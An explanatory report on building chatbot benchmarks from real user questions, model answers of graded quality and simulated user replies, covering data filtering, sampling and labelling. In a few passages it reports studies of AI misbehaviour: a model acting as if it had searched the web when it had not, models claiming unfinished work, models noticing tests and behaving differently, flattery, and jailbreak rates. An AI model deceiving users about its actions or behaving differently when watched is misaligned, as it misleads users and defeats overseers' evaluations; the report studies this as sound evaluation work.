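# Building chatbot benchmarks from real user questions, model answers of graded quality and simulated user replies

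## What these benchmarks contain and what they test

A chatbot benchmark is a fixed set of test conversations and a rule for scoring how a system handles them. Developers run it on each new version of a chatbot and compare the results. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions with one right answer. Others start from questions that people asked a chatbot for their own reasons. These questions often have no single right answer, and what matters is whether the person got what they wanted. Some builders then use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write several answers of differing quality to each question. Another language model writes how the user might reply to each answer.

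### The parts of an exchange

In an invented example, someone types "my sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover, do i have to throw it out". One model answers well, another answers badly, and a simulated user replies to each.

| | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant wrote | No, it's just hungry. Pour off all but a spoonful and feed it equal weights of flour and water twice a day. The smell should fade within a few days. Throw it out only if you see mould or pink or orange streaks. | Sourdough starters can develop a range of smells during fermentation. Some are normal and some are not. Good hygiene and proper storage are important for a healthy starter. |
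| What the simulated user wrote next | ok great, if i start tonight can i bake on saturday | so do i throw it out or not |

An *exchange* is a user question, one answer to it and the reply that follows, so the table holds two exchanges that share a question. In a real benchmark, only the question comes from a person. A model called the *user simulator* plays the user and writes the *simulated reply*. The builder arranged for one answer to be better than the other, perhaps by using a stronger model, and labelled each with the quality it should have. This label is called the *intended grade* until someone has checked it, and neither the chatbot nor the simulated user sees it. Several answers to one question with a known intended order are *graded answers*.

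Neither simulated user above gives thanks or complains, so their replies are harder to interpret than they look. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbots automatically, uses a five-point rubric of user acceptance: 5 for open praise, 4 for a follow-up that builds on the answer, 3 for a neutral reaction, 2 for friction and 1 for total rejection. The question about Saturday would get a 4 and the repeated question probably a 2. The grading prompt in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has only three categories, critique, praise and neutral, and a genuine follow-up question counts as neutral. The Saturday question is therefore a mild success under the first scheme and no evidence under the second. A builder has to decide how to count such follow-ups before labelling any replies.

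In this report's running example, a builder takes 500 questions from a public collection of real chats such as WildChat, obtains four answers to each with intended grades from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and has a user simulator write one reply to each answer. This produces 2,000 exchanges, made up of 500 human questions, 2,000 synthetic answers and 2,000 synthetic replies.

### Three kinds of system to test

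The same exchanges can test a chatbot, a model that grades chatbots, or a tool that infers whether users are satisfied, but the input differs in each case. A chatbot that has to continue a conversation receives a *prefix*, the part that stays fixed while it writes the next turn.

| System under test | Receives | Produces | Items in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, answering afresh | question | an answer | 500 questions |
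| Chatbot, recovering | question, answer and reply as a prefix | the next turn | up to 2,000 prefixes |
| LLM judge or reward model | question and two answers | a choice between them | 3,000 pairs |
| Satisfaction estimator | question, answer and reply | a verdict on the user's satisfaction | 2,000 exchanges |

**Chatbots.** A chatbot that answers afresh needs only the question from the benchmark; the graded answers are useful only as points of comparison, if at all. Recovery needs the whole exchange, including a user reply with *pushback*, meaning that the user doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said. After "so do i throw it out or not", a good chatbot says no and explains the feeding. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on both tasks, using 4,900 questions from a Chinese assistant's logs whose original answer had drawn explicit negative feedback, and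 500 conversations from the same logs that end in a complaint. The scoring model rated 41.2% of GPT-5.5's fresh answers as good, but only 9.9% of its responses to complaints. Part of that gap may come from the scoring model, which predicted real users' feedback correctly 77.2% of the time and could score more harshly once a conversation contains a complaint. Recovery still matters in practice, because in a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor attempt at recovery.

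Users can also push back on a good answer, in which case the chatbot should keep its answer. *FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers both situations with 591 items, each containing a user query, a preset answer, user feedback and a checklist for scoring the chatbot's next reply. Some of the preset answers have a fault to correct, while others are sound and the user challenges them with misinformation or made-up credentials.

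**LLM judges and reward models.** Nobody can read every answer that every version of a chatbot produces, so developers hand the grading to models. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it to score an answer or to choose the better of two. A *reward model* has had special training, usually on pairs of answers where people picked one, and gives an answer a numerical score that predicts human preference. In a common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

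1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

To test either kind of grader, the builder shows it a question with two graded answers and counts how often the grader picks the higher-graded one. Four answers per question make six pairs, which gives the 3,000 pairs in the running example. Random guessing would get about half of them right. This test doesn't use the simulated user replies, and the builder should hide them from the grader because a reply like "so do i throw it out or not" reveals which answer failed.

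*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests how often judges pick the answer that a real user preferred, using 800 human-verified pairs. Eighteen prompted models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the user on 55% to 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on cases where users had asked for a second answer reached 76.9%. Its training probably gave it some advantage, since some of the test pairs came from the same kind of event. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7%. Even after reading both answers, they disagreed with the user on about one pair in six, and a benchmark that treats one answer as simply better hides that disagreement.

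**Satisfaction estimators.** Companies also want to know how their users fare in *production data*, the conversations from a chatbot's actual deployment. Users seldom tell them. In 40,000 sessions that Hong and colleagues sampled for UXBench, the dislike button accounted for 65 signals. A satisfaction estimator instead infers from the text whether the user got what they needed. As *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) explains, it can do this before the user's next message, from the conversation so far, or after it, with the user's reaction as evidence. Estimating beforehand is harder but leaves the system time to adjust its approach. A simulated reply is useful only to an estimator that works afterwards.

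*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for estimating user dissatisfaction on 824 user messages from 107 real ChatGPT conversations. The users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method ranks the dissatisfied messages above the rest. Random ranking scores 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages. The best method reached 33.2%, and GPT-5.1, given only the user's message and no worked examples, reached 25.9%. The set is small, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but scores were low overall because dissatisfaction can be hard to infer from a message. One dissatisfied user, who had wanted an Instagram bio for a watch shop, typed only "SHORTER". Another user pasted a line of code that had little to do with the previous answer, and the GPT-based estimators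 mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction.

In the running example, by contrast, the label comes from the intended grade and the evidence comes from a simulator that has just read the answer. If the simulator complains every time it meets a grade 1 answer, an estimator can score very well by learning the simulator's patterns, and the score would be weak evidence of how well the estimator works on users who type "SHORTER".

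### Why builders use synthetic parts

Questions are easy to collect because people have already typed them in huge numbers. Answers of four different qualities, and users' replies to them, are harder to collect. A log usually contains one answer to each question and at most one reply to that answer, so nobody knows what the same user would have typed after the other three. Balog and Zhai (2024) make the general point in their monograph *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that observing real users cannot show how they would have responded to a system they never saw.

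Recruiting people to read all 2,000 answers and respond is expensive, and it would have to be repeated every time the benchmark changed. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies in which the median number of participants was 20. The results also wouldn't repeat exactly. Balog and Zhai observe that even the same person behaves differently the second time, having learned something from the first, whereas a simulator can interact with every system under the same conditions.

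In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep real conversation prefixes fixed, let each candidate model write the next answer, and use an automatic evaluator to predict the user's satisfaction. They first checked the evaluator against human ratings. They present the method as a cheap screen before recruiting people and explicitly not as a substitute for them. It seems right to use synthetic replies in the same way.

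Builders can also control the quality of answers made for a benchmark. If they need an answer that is wrong in a particular way, they can ask for a *corrupted answer*, which is a good answer with a specific, recorded fault added. Real logs contain many faulty answers, but no record of what is wrong with them.

### Where user simulation came from

User simulators predate today's chatbots. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young trace the use of statistical user models for evaluation to Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini in 1997. Dialogue systems then did narrow jobs such as booking flights, and the simulator produced coded actions instead of sentences. The 1997 model estimated the probability of each user action given only the system's last action. When asked for a departure city, the simulated user would probably name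 one, but it had no goal, so it could change its destination from turn to turn and keep talking indefinitely.

Later designs gave the simulated user a goal. In the best-known design, from *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007), the simulated user has a list of constraints, a list of things to find out, and a stack of pending actions. In the paper's example, the user wants a central bar that serves beer and needs its name, address and phone number. When the system proposes a wine bar and asks about price, two actions go onto the stack with the correction on top, so the user insists on beer first and mentions the price a turn later. The group trained a dialogue system on simulated users and then tried it on 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 dialogues successfully, which suggests that a simulator can be useful without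 being very lifelike.

From about 2016, researchers trained neural networks on recorded dialogues to predict the user's next action, and soon to write the user's sentences directly. According to Balog and Zhai, this made the simulated user more fluent, but the experimenter could no longer see or set the reasons for its behaviour. Large language models then removed the need for training dialogues. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes rule-based simulators as stable and cheap but brittle on the open-ended prompts that chatbots handle. With a language model, a builder can describe the user in a prompt and get a plausible turn on any subject.

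Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the task as sampling the next utterance u_t from

P(u_t | C_{t−1}, Ψ),

where C_{t−1} is the conversation so far and Ψ is whatever the simulator knows about the person, such as age, interests or past chats. In the sourdough exchange, C_{t−1} is the question and one answer, and Ψ is empty unless the builder invents a baker.

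Balog and Zhai report that prompted simulators can abandon their goal after a misunderstanding, repeat themselves in a loop with the system, or start to act as the assistant. *MUSE* (2026) cites findings that models tuned to be helpful assistants differ fundamentally from human users, which is why some builders now train simulators on real users' messages. Open conversation also makes success harder to define. The bar-seeker of 2007 had an explicit goal, so anyone could check whether the system had met it. Without such a goal, as with the question about a smelly starter, the benchmark has to rely on the grades to define success.

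### What each part takes for granted

A benchmark's questions should represent how people use chatbots, but builders often depart from this on purpose. Hong and colleagues drew UXBench's answering task only from questions that the assistant had already answered badly, because easy questions do little to separate strong models. This sharpens the comparison between chatbots, but it means a score of 41.2% doesn't estimate the share of ordinary users a chatbot satisfies.

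The intended grades should match the answers' actual quality. A pair is an *inversion* when the answer with the lower intended grade is the better one. Generated text can miss its intended quality. Abolghasemi and colleagues told GPT-4 to rewrite the system's last turn in booking dialogues so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. Human annotators confirmed the change in 63.8% of cases in one collection and 80.3% in another, and the researchers kept only the confirmed cases. Their task was harder than writing one good and one vague answer about sourdough, so these rates do not apply directly here. But if a tenth of the 3,000 pairs in the running example were inversions and nobody checked, a judge that always picked the better answer would score 90%, and a worse judge that shared the builder's mistakes could score higher.

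The simulated replies should be what people would say, but how much this matters depends on the use. For a recovery test, it may be enough that somebody could have written the reply. Li and colleagues found that most feedback in their logs was simple and similar, so they had GPT-4o draft more detailed feedback and annotators revise it. This made their test of chatbots more varied but the simulated user less typical. An estimator test needs typical users, who complain about as often as real users do and mostly keep quiet about a mediocre answer if real users do.

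## Choosing the questions from real conversations

The running example needs 500 questions, and public collections hold millions of conversations. Most of the work lies in deciding what to leave out.

### Where public questions come from

Benchmark builders outside the AI companies mostly use WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and prompts from the website Chatbot Arena. To create WildChat, a research team offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In return, users explicitly consented to the team collecting and publishing their conversations with identifying details removed. The first large release, WildChat-1M, covers April 2023 to May 2024 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). A later release, WildChat-4.8M, repeats most of those conversations and adds newer ones, mainly with GPT-4o and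 GPT-4.1-mini.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023 with 25 models. They come from a demo site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors agreed to the release by accepting the site's terms of use, which is weaker consent than WildChat's opt-in. The Arena's operators have also published sets of prompts with the votes.

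None of these groups is a random sample of chatbot users. LMSYS-Chat-1M describes its users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, so its data probably contains more riddles and trick questions than office conversations would. WildChat's users had to find a page on a developers' site, and people who wanted free access to GPT-4 had a good reason to look for it. They also knew strangers might read what they typed. Sheahan and Carroll expected voluntarily shared chats to under-represent sensitive uses.

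### What each filter removes

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give a count for each step of filtering both WildChat releases. They wanted training data for user simulators, but choosing benchmark questions would begin in much the same way.

| Conversations left | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, without toxic conversations | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
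| After removing identical conversations | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| After removing overlap with WildChat-1M | – | 2,110,103 |
| English only | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| After removing common seven-word phrases | 301,396 | 247,830 |

The release that starts with almost four times as many conversations ends up with fewer, partly because of the step in the third row. Suh and colleagues included that step because they needed two collections with no overlap, but a builder who doesn't need this can skip it.

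The public version of WildChat-4.8M has already been filtered for toxicity, which removed 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the original collection. For WildChat-1M, OpenAI's moderation service and an open classifier called Detoxify flagged the toxic conversations. Classifiers of this kind can also flag questions about sexual health, an abusive partner or the plot of a crime novel. They can also flag conversations in which users swear at the assistant after a bad answer, which would be useful for testing how a chatbot recovers from complaints. The full versions are available under restricted access.

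Removing identical conversations loses little information. Conversations count as identical only if both the user's and the assistant's words match, so most duplicates are probably copies of one record rather than records of two people asking the same question.

The language filter halves what remains of WildChat-4.8M. Keeping only English makes sense if the people who check the answers read only English, but the benchmark then can't support claims about users of other languages. The language labels also contain mistakes. After filtering WildChat by language for *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still had to remove some non-English messages by hand.

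The last step removes the most conversations. To filter out prompts that people copy from one another and send with a few words changed, Suh and colleagues dropped every conversation whose opening message contains a run of seven words that occurs more than 100 times in the collection. One such template accounts for as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. If 500 questions were drawn at random from a million conversations, about 40 would come from that template.

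Still, the rule is crude. "Can you help me write an email" is seven words long, and in a big enough collection it will appear more than 100 times without anyone copying it. Because the limit stays at 100, the filter gets stricter as the collection grows. That may partly explain why it removed 36% of the English part of WildChat-1M but 76% of the English part of WildChat-4.8M.

In *MemBubble*, a benchmark of how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its answers, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) filtered templates less strictly. They grouped conversations whose opening messages start with the same 200 characters and kept one from each group. This seems better for a question benchmark, because people do use templates and one copy is enough to see how a chatbot handles each. However, they kept the conversation with the most messages, and choosing one at random from each group would be fairer.

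Neither rule catches a person who sends thousands of different prompts. WildChat includes a scrambled form of each user's internet address, which Suh and colleagues used to keep all of one user's conversations on the same side of the split between training and test data. A benchmark builder could use it to allow only one question per address. This cap would move the 500 questions from a sample of messages toward a sample of people, although a whole school can share one address.

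LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces names with placeholders such as NAME_1, and WildChat contains longer placeholders from an anonymisation tool called Presidio. Tan and colleagues discarded every conversation with a placeholder, because it can hide what the user meant. This removes many letters, family disputes and questions about colleagues, which are common reasons to ask for help. Replacing the placeholders with invented names would keep most of these conversations usable.

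Other filters suit only the studies they were designed for. Tan and colleagues also excluded role-play and conversations that consist mainly of rewriting, translating or summarising, because they were looking for users' lasting preferences. A general chatbot benchmark needs those kinds of requests. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, wanted to simulate longer conversations, so they dropped those with a single user message and were left with 199,249 from WildChat-4.8M. A benchmark builder who needs only the opening question would lose usable questions by applying this filter.

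A benchmark with graded answers also has to filter out questions that don't leave room for better and worse answers, which these projects didn't need to do. About 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled contain only a greeting, and it is hard to write four answers of clearly different quality to a greeting.

### A representative sample or a selected one

With a clean pool, the builder can draw 500 questions at random or pick the ones that seem most useful. A random sample supports estimates of how a chatbot does in ordinary use, as far as the pool resembles ordinary use. If the chatbot answers half of the 500 questions well, the 95% margin of error is

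1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.044,

or about four percentage points either way. Two good chatbots may well differ by less than that, especially when most of the questions are easy. Rare faults are a bigger problem. If a fault occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 500 answers, that chance reaches 95% only for faults that occur in about 0.6% of answers or more.

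Benchmark builders choose questions on which models fail or differ. In 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena built a pipeline called BenchBuilder to do this and applied it to 200,000 Arena prompts. Software sorted the prompts into more than 4,000 topics, and a language model checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The group kept 250 topics with high average scores and drew two prompts from each. These 500 prompts make up the Arena-Hard benchmark.

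WildBench, from the same year, has 1,024 tasks from conversations that the WildChat team held back from the public release. Language models rated the difficulty of candidate tasks, and the builders dropped those that every model rated easy. As Suh and colleagues describe it, a chatbot receives the conversation up to the last user message and writes the next answer, which a judge compares with a checklist of about 11 items written for that task. They report a strong correlation between WildBench scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena votes (r² = 0.94). So a set of hard questions can rank chatbots much as Arena visitors do, even if it isn't a representative sample of what people ask. Both sets were difficult for the models of 2024, but questions get easier as models improve.

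EUDAIMONIA is an example of heavy selection for a narrow target. Huang and colleagues started with 3.2 million public WildChat conversations and looked for ordinary small talk that leads chatbots to flatter users, claim human experience or fail to disclose that they are AI.

| Step | Left |
|---|---|
| English, without duplicates | 1,442,077 |
| Casual chat, as judged by a small, cheap model | 560,969 |
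| ChatGPT's logged reply breaks a rule, as judged by the small model and then two stronger ones | 1,047 |
| Without repeats and near-repeats | 368 |
| After reading by hand | 322 |

Running the cheaper judges first keeps the cost down, because the strongest model is run only on the questions they accept. However, any question that a cheaper model wrongly rejects is lost.

Huang and colleagues chose questions based on ChatGPT's replies, which might have made the set unfairly hard on OpenAI's models. They therefore had three models from different companies answer each question, and added every rule that any of them broke to the list of things to check. This makes the checks fairer, but the set still leaves out questions that ChatGPT handled well and another company's model would not have.

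They also added 647 rewritten questions to the 322 natural ones. A language model reworded near misses to make a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. Small talk makes up 47.8% of the natural questions, while personal development makes up 45.7% of the rewritten ones. Across 26 models, violation rates on the two sets correlated at 0.92, but some models' rates differed noticeably between them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, failed 33.5% of the checks on natural questions and 26.5% on rewritten ones. Choosing different questions can thus move a score by seven points while leaving the ranking mostly intact. These rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, since each natural question was included because a chatbot had already failed on it.

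### Replaying a random sample of real traffic

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a large test of the opposite approach. They pick user messages at random from conversations with a model already in use, keep each conversation unchanged up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. A grader model checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using a tool. The share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is out, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

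The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Even this random sample of the company's own data misses a good deal of use, because Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' chats, enterprise accounts, the developer interface, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file.

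The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their random sample with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample gave the right direction for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where no model had failed and the test therefore gave no direction. The random sample had no advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

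Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or a little under 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was in forecasting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

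The method did not beat that assumption overall. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the rates that moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer for 8 of those 11. Developers most want to know about these cases, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Because the prefixes and the model then matched the deployment, any remaining error had to come from the artificial setting, such as differences in how the model ran or how its tools behaved. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors, and using prefixes a few months old contributed less. The researchers estimate that with a perfect setting, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

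They also tried simulating several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, though they call these experiments preliminary and give no figures. A benchmark that only counts faults in answers may well need just a real conversation prefix and one new answer, without simulated replies. The finding has little bearing on tests of recovery or satisfaction, which need a user's reaction to a particular answer.

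Real prefixes also make a test harder to recognise, which matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of standard evaluations. A simulated user reply in the prefix might make the test easier to recognise if it doesn't sound like a person.

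Random samples remain poor at finding rare faults, even at this scale. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing more of the conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for this afterwards. The same trick works for a small benchmark. Suppose a tenth of the pool is hard, and the builder takes 250 questions from that tenth and 250 from the rest. A chatbot that answers 40% of the hard questions well and 90% of the others has a plain average of 65%. Weighting each part by its share of the pool gives

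0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%,

which estimates performance on the whole pool. The builder has to record how each question got in, because nobody can work out the weights later.

### WildChat in place of private logs

Most builders can't get production data, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace it. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had each of five OpenAI models write a new final answer. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in the models' real traffic.

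For the categories that concern misalignment, such as a model claiming work it hasn't done, the forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. The average error rose to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. Across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues, who compared three of the models, report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

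Sheahan and Carroll connect six categories with agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools, and report errors for these about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure and the average of 3.6 can't be the same kind of average, because six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic. A few very large errors probably account for the discrepancy. In any case, WildChat contains little agentic work, and about 67% of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages.

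Bigger differences between models show up more clearly. Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general model quality.

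WildChat therefore seems good enough to show which conversational faults are common or rare, and to distinguish models that differ a lot. It is a poor basis for estimating exact rates or choosing between two similar models. However, all this evidence concerns misbehaviour. Neither study measured whether WildChat questions predict how often today's users get what they want.

### Old questions, private questions and questions models have seen

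The conversations in WildChat-1M are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took place two to three years before the traffic that Sheahan and Carroll compared them with. Users ask for more as they learn what a chatbot can do, so the older requests are probably smaller. An opening question like the one about the sourdough starter is still useful, but later messages are less so because many respond to mistakes that current models no longer make. The right answer to some questions, such as "who is the prime minister", has also changed. A builder can drop these questions or put the original date in the prompt, as long as every model gets the same date.

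Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. System prompts and other settings also changed during those weeks, so changes in users' questions may not be the only cause. A builder with access to production data should still draw the 500 questions from more than one week.

Privacy is harder to settle, because a user's consent doesn't cover the people they write about. Users paste in emails, medical notes and quarrels with relatives. Software can remove the names and still leave a story that a neighbour would recognise. Huang and colleagues note that many of their questions disclose loneliness or distress, and they publish no user metadata. Five hundred questions are few enough for someone to read in full, and they should do so before any model writes an answer, because building the benchmark may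 involve sending each question to several companies. Gul and colleagues warn that simulators trained on user logs may repeat private information, so someone should read the simulated replies too.

The third problem is *contamination*, where a model under test has already trained on the test material. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have been public for years and make attractive training data. A builder should assume that many recent models have trained on these questions, often with an older model's answer attached. Moving to the newer WildChat release only partly helps, because 758,979 of its conversations, more than a quarter of those left after removing duplicates, also appear in WildChat-1M.

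It is unclear how much this inflates scores. The effect is probably smaller than on an exam, because an open-ended question has no single answer to memorise. It also depends on the system being tested. A chatbot that writes its own answers is the most exposed. An LLM judge is less exposed, because the builder has only just generated the answers it compares. A simulator trained on WildChat may have learned what the same user typed next, so the builder should check the simulator's training data against the chosen questions.

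The surest protection is to use questions that nobody has published, as RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, does. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues published their opening questions in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations and the labels for them. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the two lowest violation rates on the published questions and on the withheld conversations. Across the 15 models tested on both sets, the rankings correlated at 0.73. This is fair evidence that the newest models had not simply learned the published questions. However, the withheld conversations also come from WildChat, so their text was already public. Only the selection and the labels were secret, which guards against tuning a model to the benchmark but not against training on the conversations.

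## Using stronger and weaker models to get better and worse answers

The running example needs four answers of different quality to each of its 500 questions. To get them without writing or reading any answers, a builder can choose four models of clearly different capability, send every question to all four, and use each model's rank as the intended grade of its answers, from 1 for the weakest model to 4 for the strongest.

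Capability can mean a rating from a site such as Chatbot Arena, or simply size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Many developers release the same design in several sizes. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in seven, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (usually written 0.5B and 72B). Labels based on rank cost nothing, but some will be wrong, because strong models sometimes answer badly and weak ones sometimes answer well.

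### How rank came to stand for quality

The method comes from model training, which required huge numbers of answer pairs where the better answer was known. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a reward model without paying anyone to compare answers. Earlier work had found that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and from models with longer prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that larger models give better answers than smaller ones, and that answers improve with more and better example conversations in the prompt. They had five versions of Meta's LLaMA answer 10,000 questions, from a 7B model with one ordinary example, ranked lowest, to a 30B model with three carefully written examples, ranked highest.

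They describe their assumptions as "often wrong", because the same model can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. They therefore filtered the pairs. One filter removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know", and pairs whose supposedly better answer was suspiciously short. Another kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on answers from the website Stack Exchange, ranked the two answers in the same order. Five answers to each of 10,000 questions could make up to 100,000 pairs, and about 13,700 remained in the final set. A reward model trained on these matched people's choices on 65.2% of pairs in a public collection. Without the filter for phrases and length, the match rate fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

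Kim and colleagues also tested the rule more directly by having GPT-4 compare each version's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which gave 160 comparisons per version. The five versions won 77, 39, 17, 12 and 12 of these, from the highest rank to the lowest. The order held on average, although the bottom two tied. However, a 7B model with the careful examples, which wasn't one of the five, won 52 comparisons, more than the 30B model with ordinary examples, so a builder who ranks models by size should give them all the same prompt.

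*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used models of different strength only to vary the quality of the answers. It drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of about 64,000 questions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The pool included several sizes from the same series, so that answers in the same style could differ in quality. Later projects have used bigger pools. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5B to 671B parameters.

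In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went back to labelling answers by the rank of the model that wrote them. The original training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, uses GPT-4o to grade answers from many strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced the strong models and the grading with two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as the better one. The model they trained this way averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe.

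This supports using rank as a label less strongly than it seems to, because training tolerates wrong labels much better than a benchmark does. Geng and colleagues prove, for a simple type of classifier, that training on such pairs usually helps as long as the stronger model is right more often than the weaker one. The errors in individual pairs mostly cancel out. In a benchmark, every wrong label counts against a judge that chose correctly, so a builder needs to know how often the stronger model's answer is actually the better one.

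### How often the stronger model's answer wins

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers in their Qwen pairs, and it judged the larger model's answer to be better 80.5% of the time. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, ran a similar check on pairs of programs, one written by a 6.7B model and the other by a 1.3B model from the same family. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's program was better in 75.1% of the pairs.

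Yu and colleagues also compared strong and weak models on several kinds of coding work. Within one family, the larger model was better at everything they measured. Across families the differences were irregular, and on some abilities the supposedly weaker model did as well or better. This makes sense because models in a family usually share most of their training data and methods, while another family may have been trained much more on one kind of task. The comparison covers only coding and average abilities, so it is modest evidence about everyday questions.

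Even within a family, how models rank depends on what the builder measures. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 14.1 on a reading benchmark, while the 0.5B model scored 25.3. The 3B model resisted an average of 57.6% of attempts to *jailbreak* it, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules, compared with 71.1% for the 1.5B model. A builder whose 500 questions include harmful requests can't assume that the bigger model handled them better.

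In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer 1,000 randomly chosen user messages from WildChat. They used a reward model to compare each new answer with the one in the log, which came from a 2023 version of GPT. The new answer scored higher 88% of the time. For another 1,000 messages, where the user had reacted badly to the original answer, the new answer scored higher 89% or 90% of the time, depending on whether the reward model was also given the user's complaint.

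| Stronger model | Weaker model | Compared by | Stronger model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GPT-4o | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | GPT-4o | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2023 GPT models (WildChat) | reward model | 88–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | mostly Vicuna-13B (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | reward model | 81–88% |

Models made all these comparisons, and people would probably agree with the order less often. A model grader is likely to be more consistent than a group of people, and it may also give higher grades to answers in the style of strong models, regardless of content.

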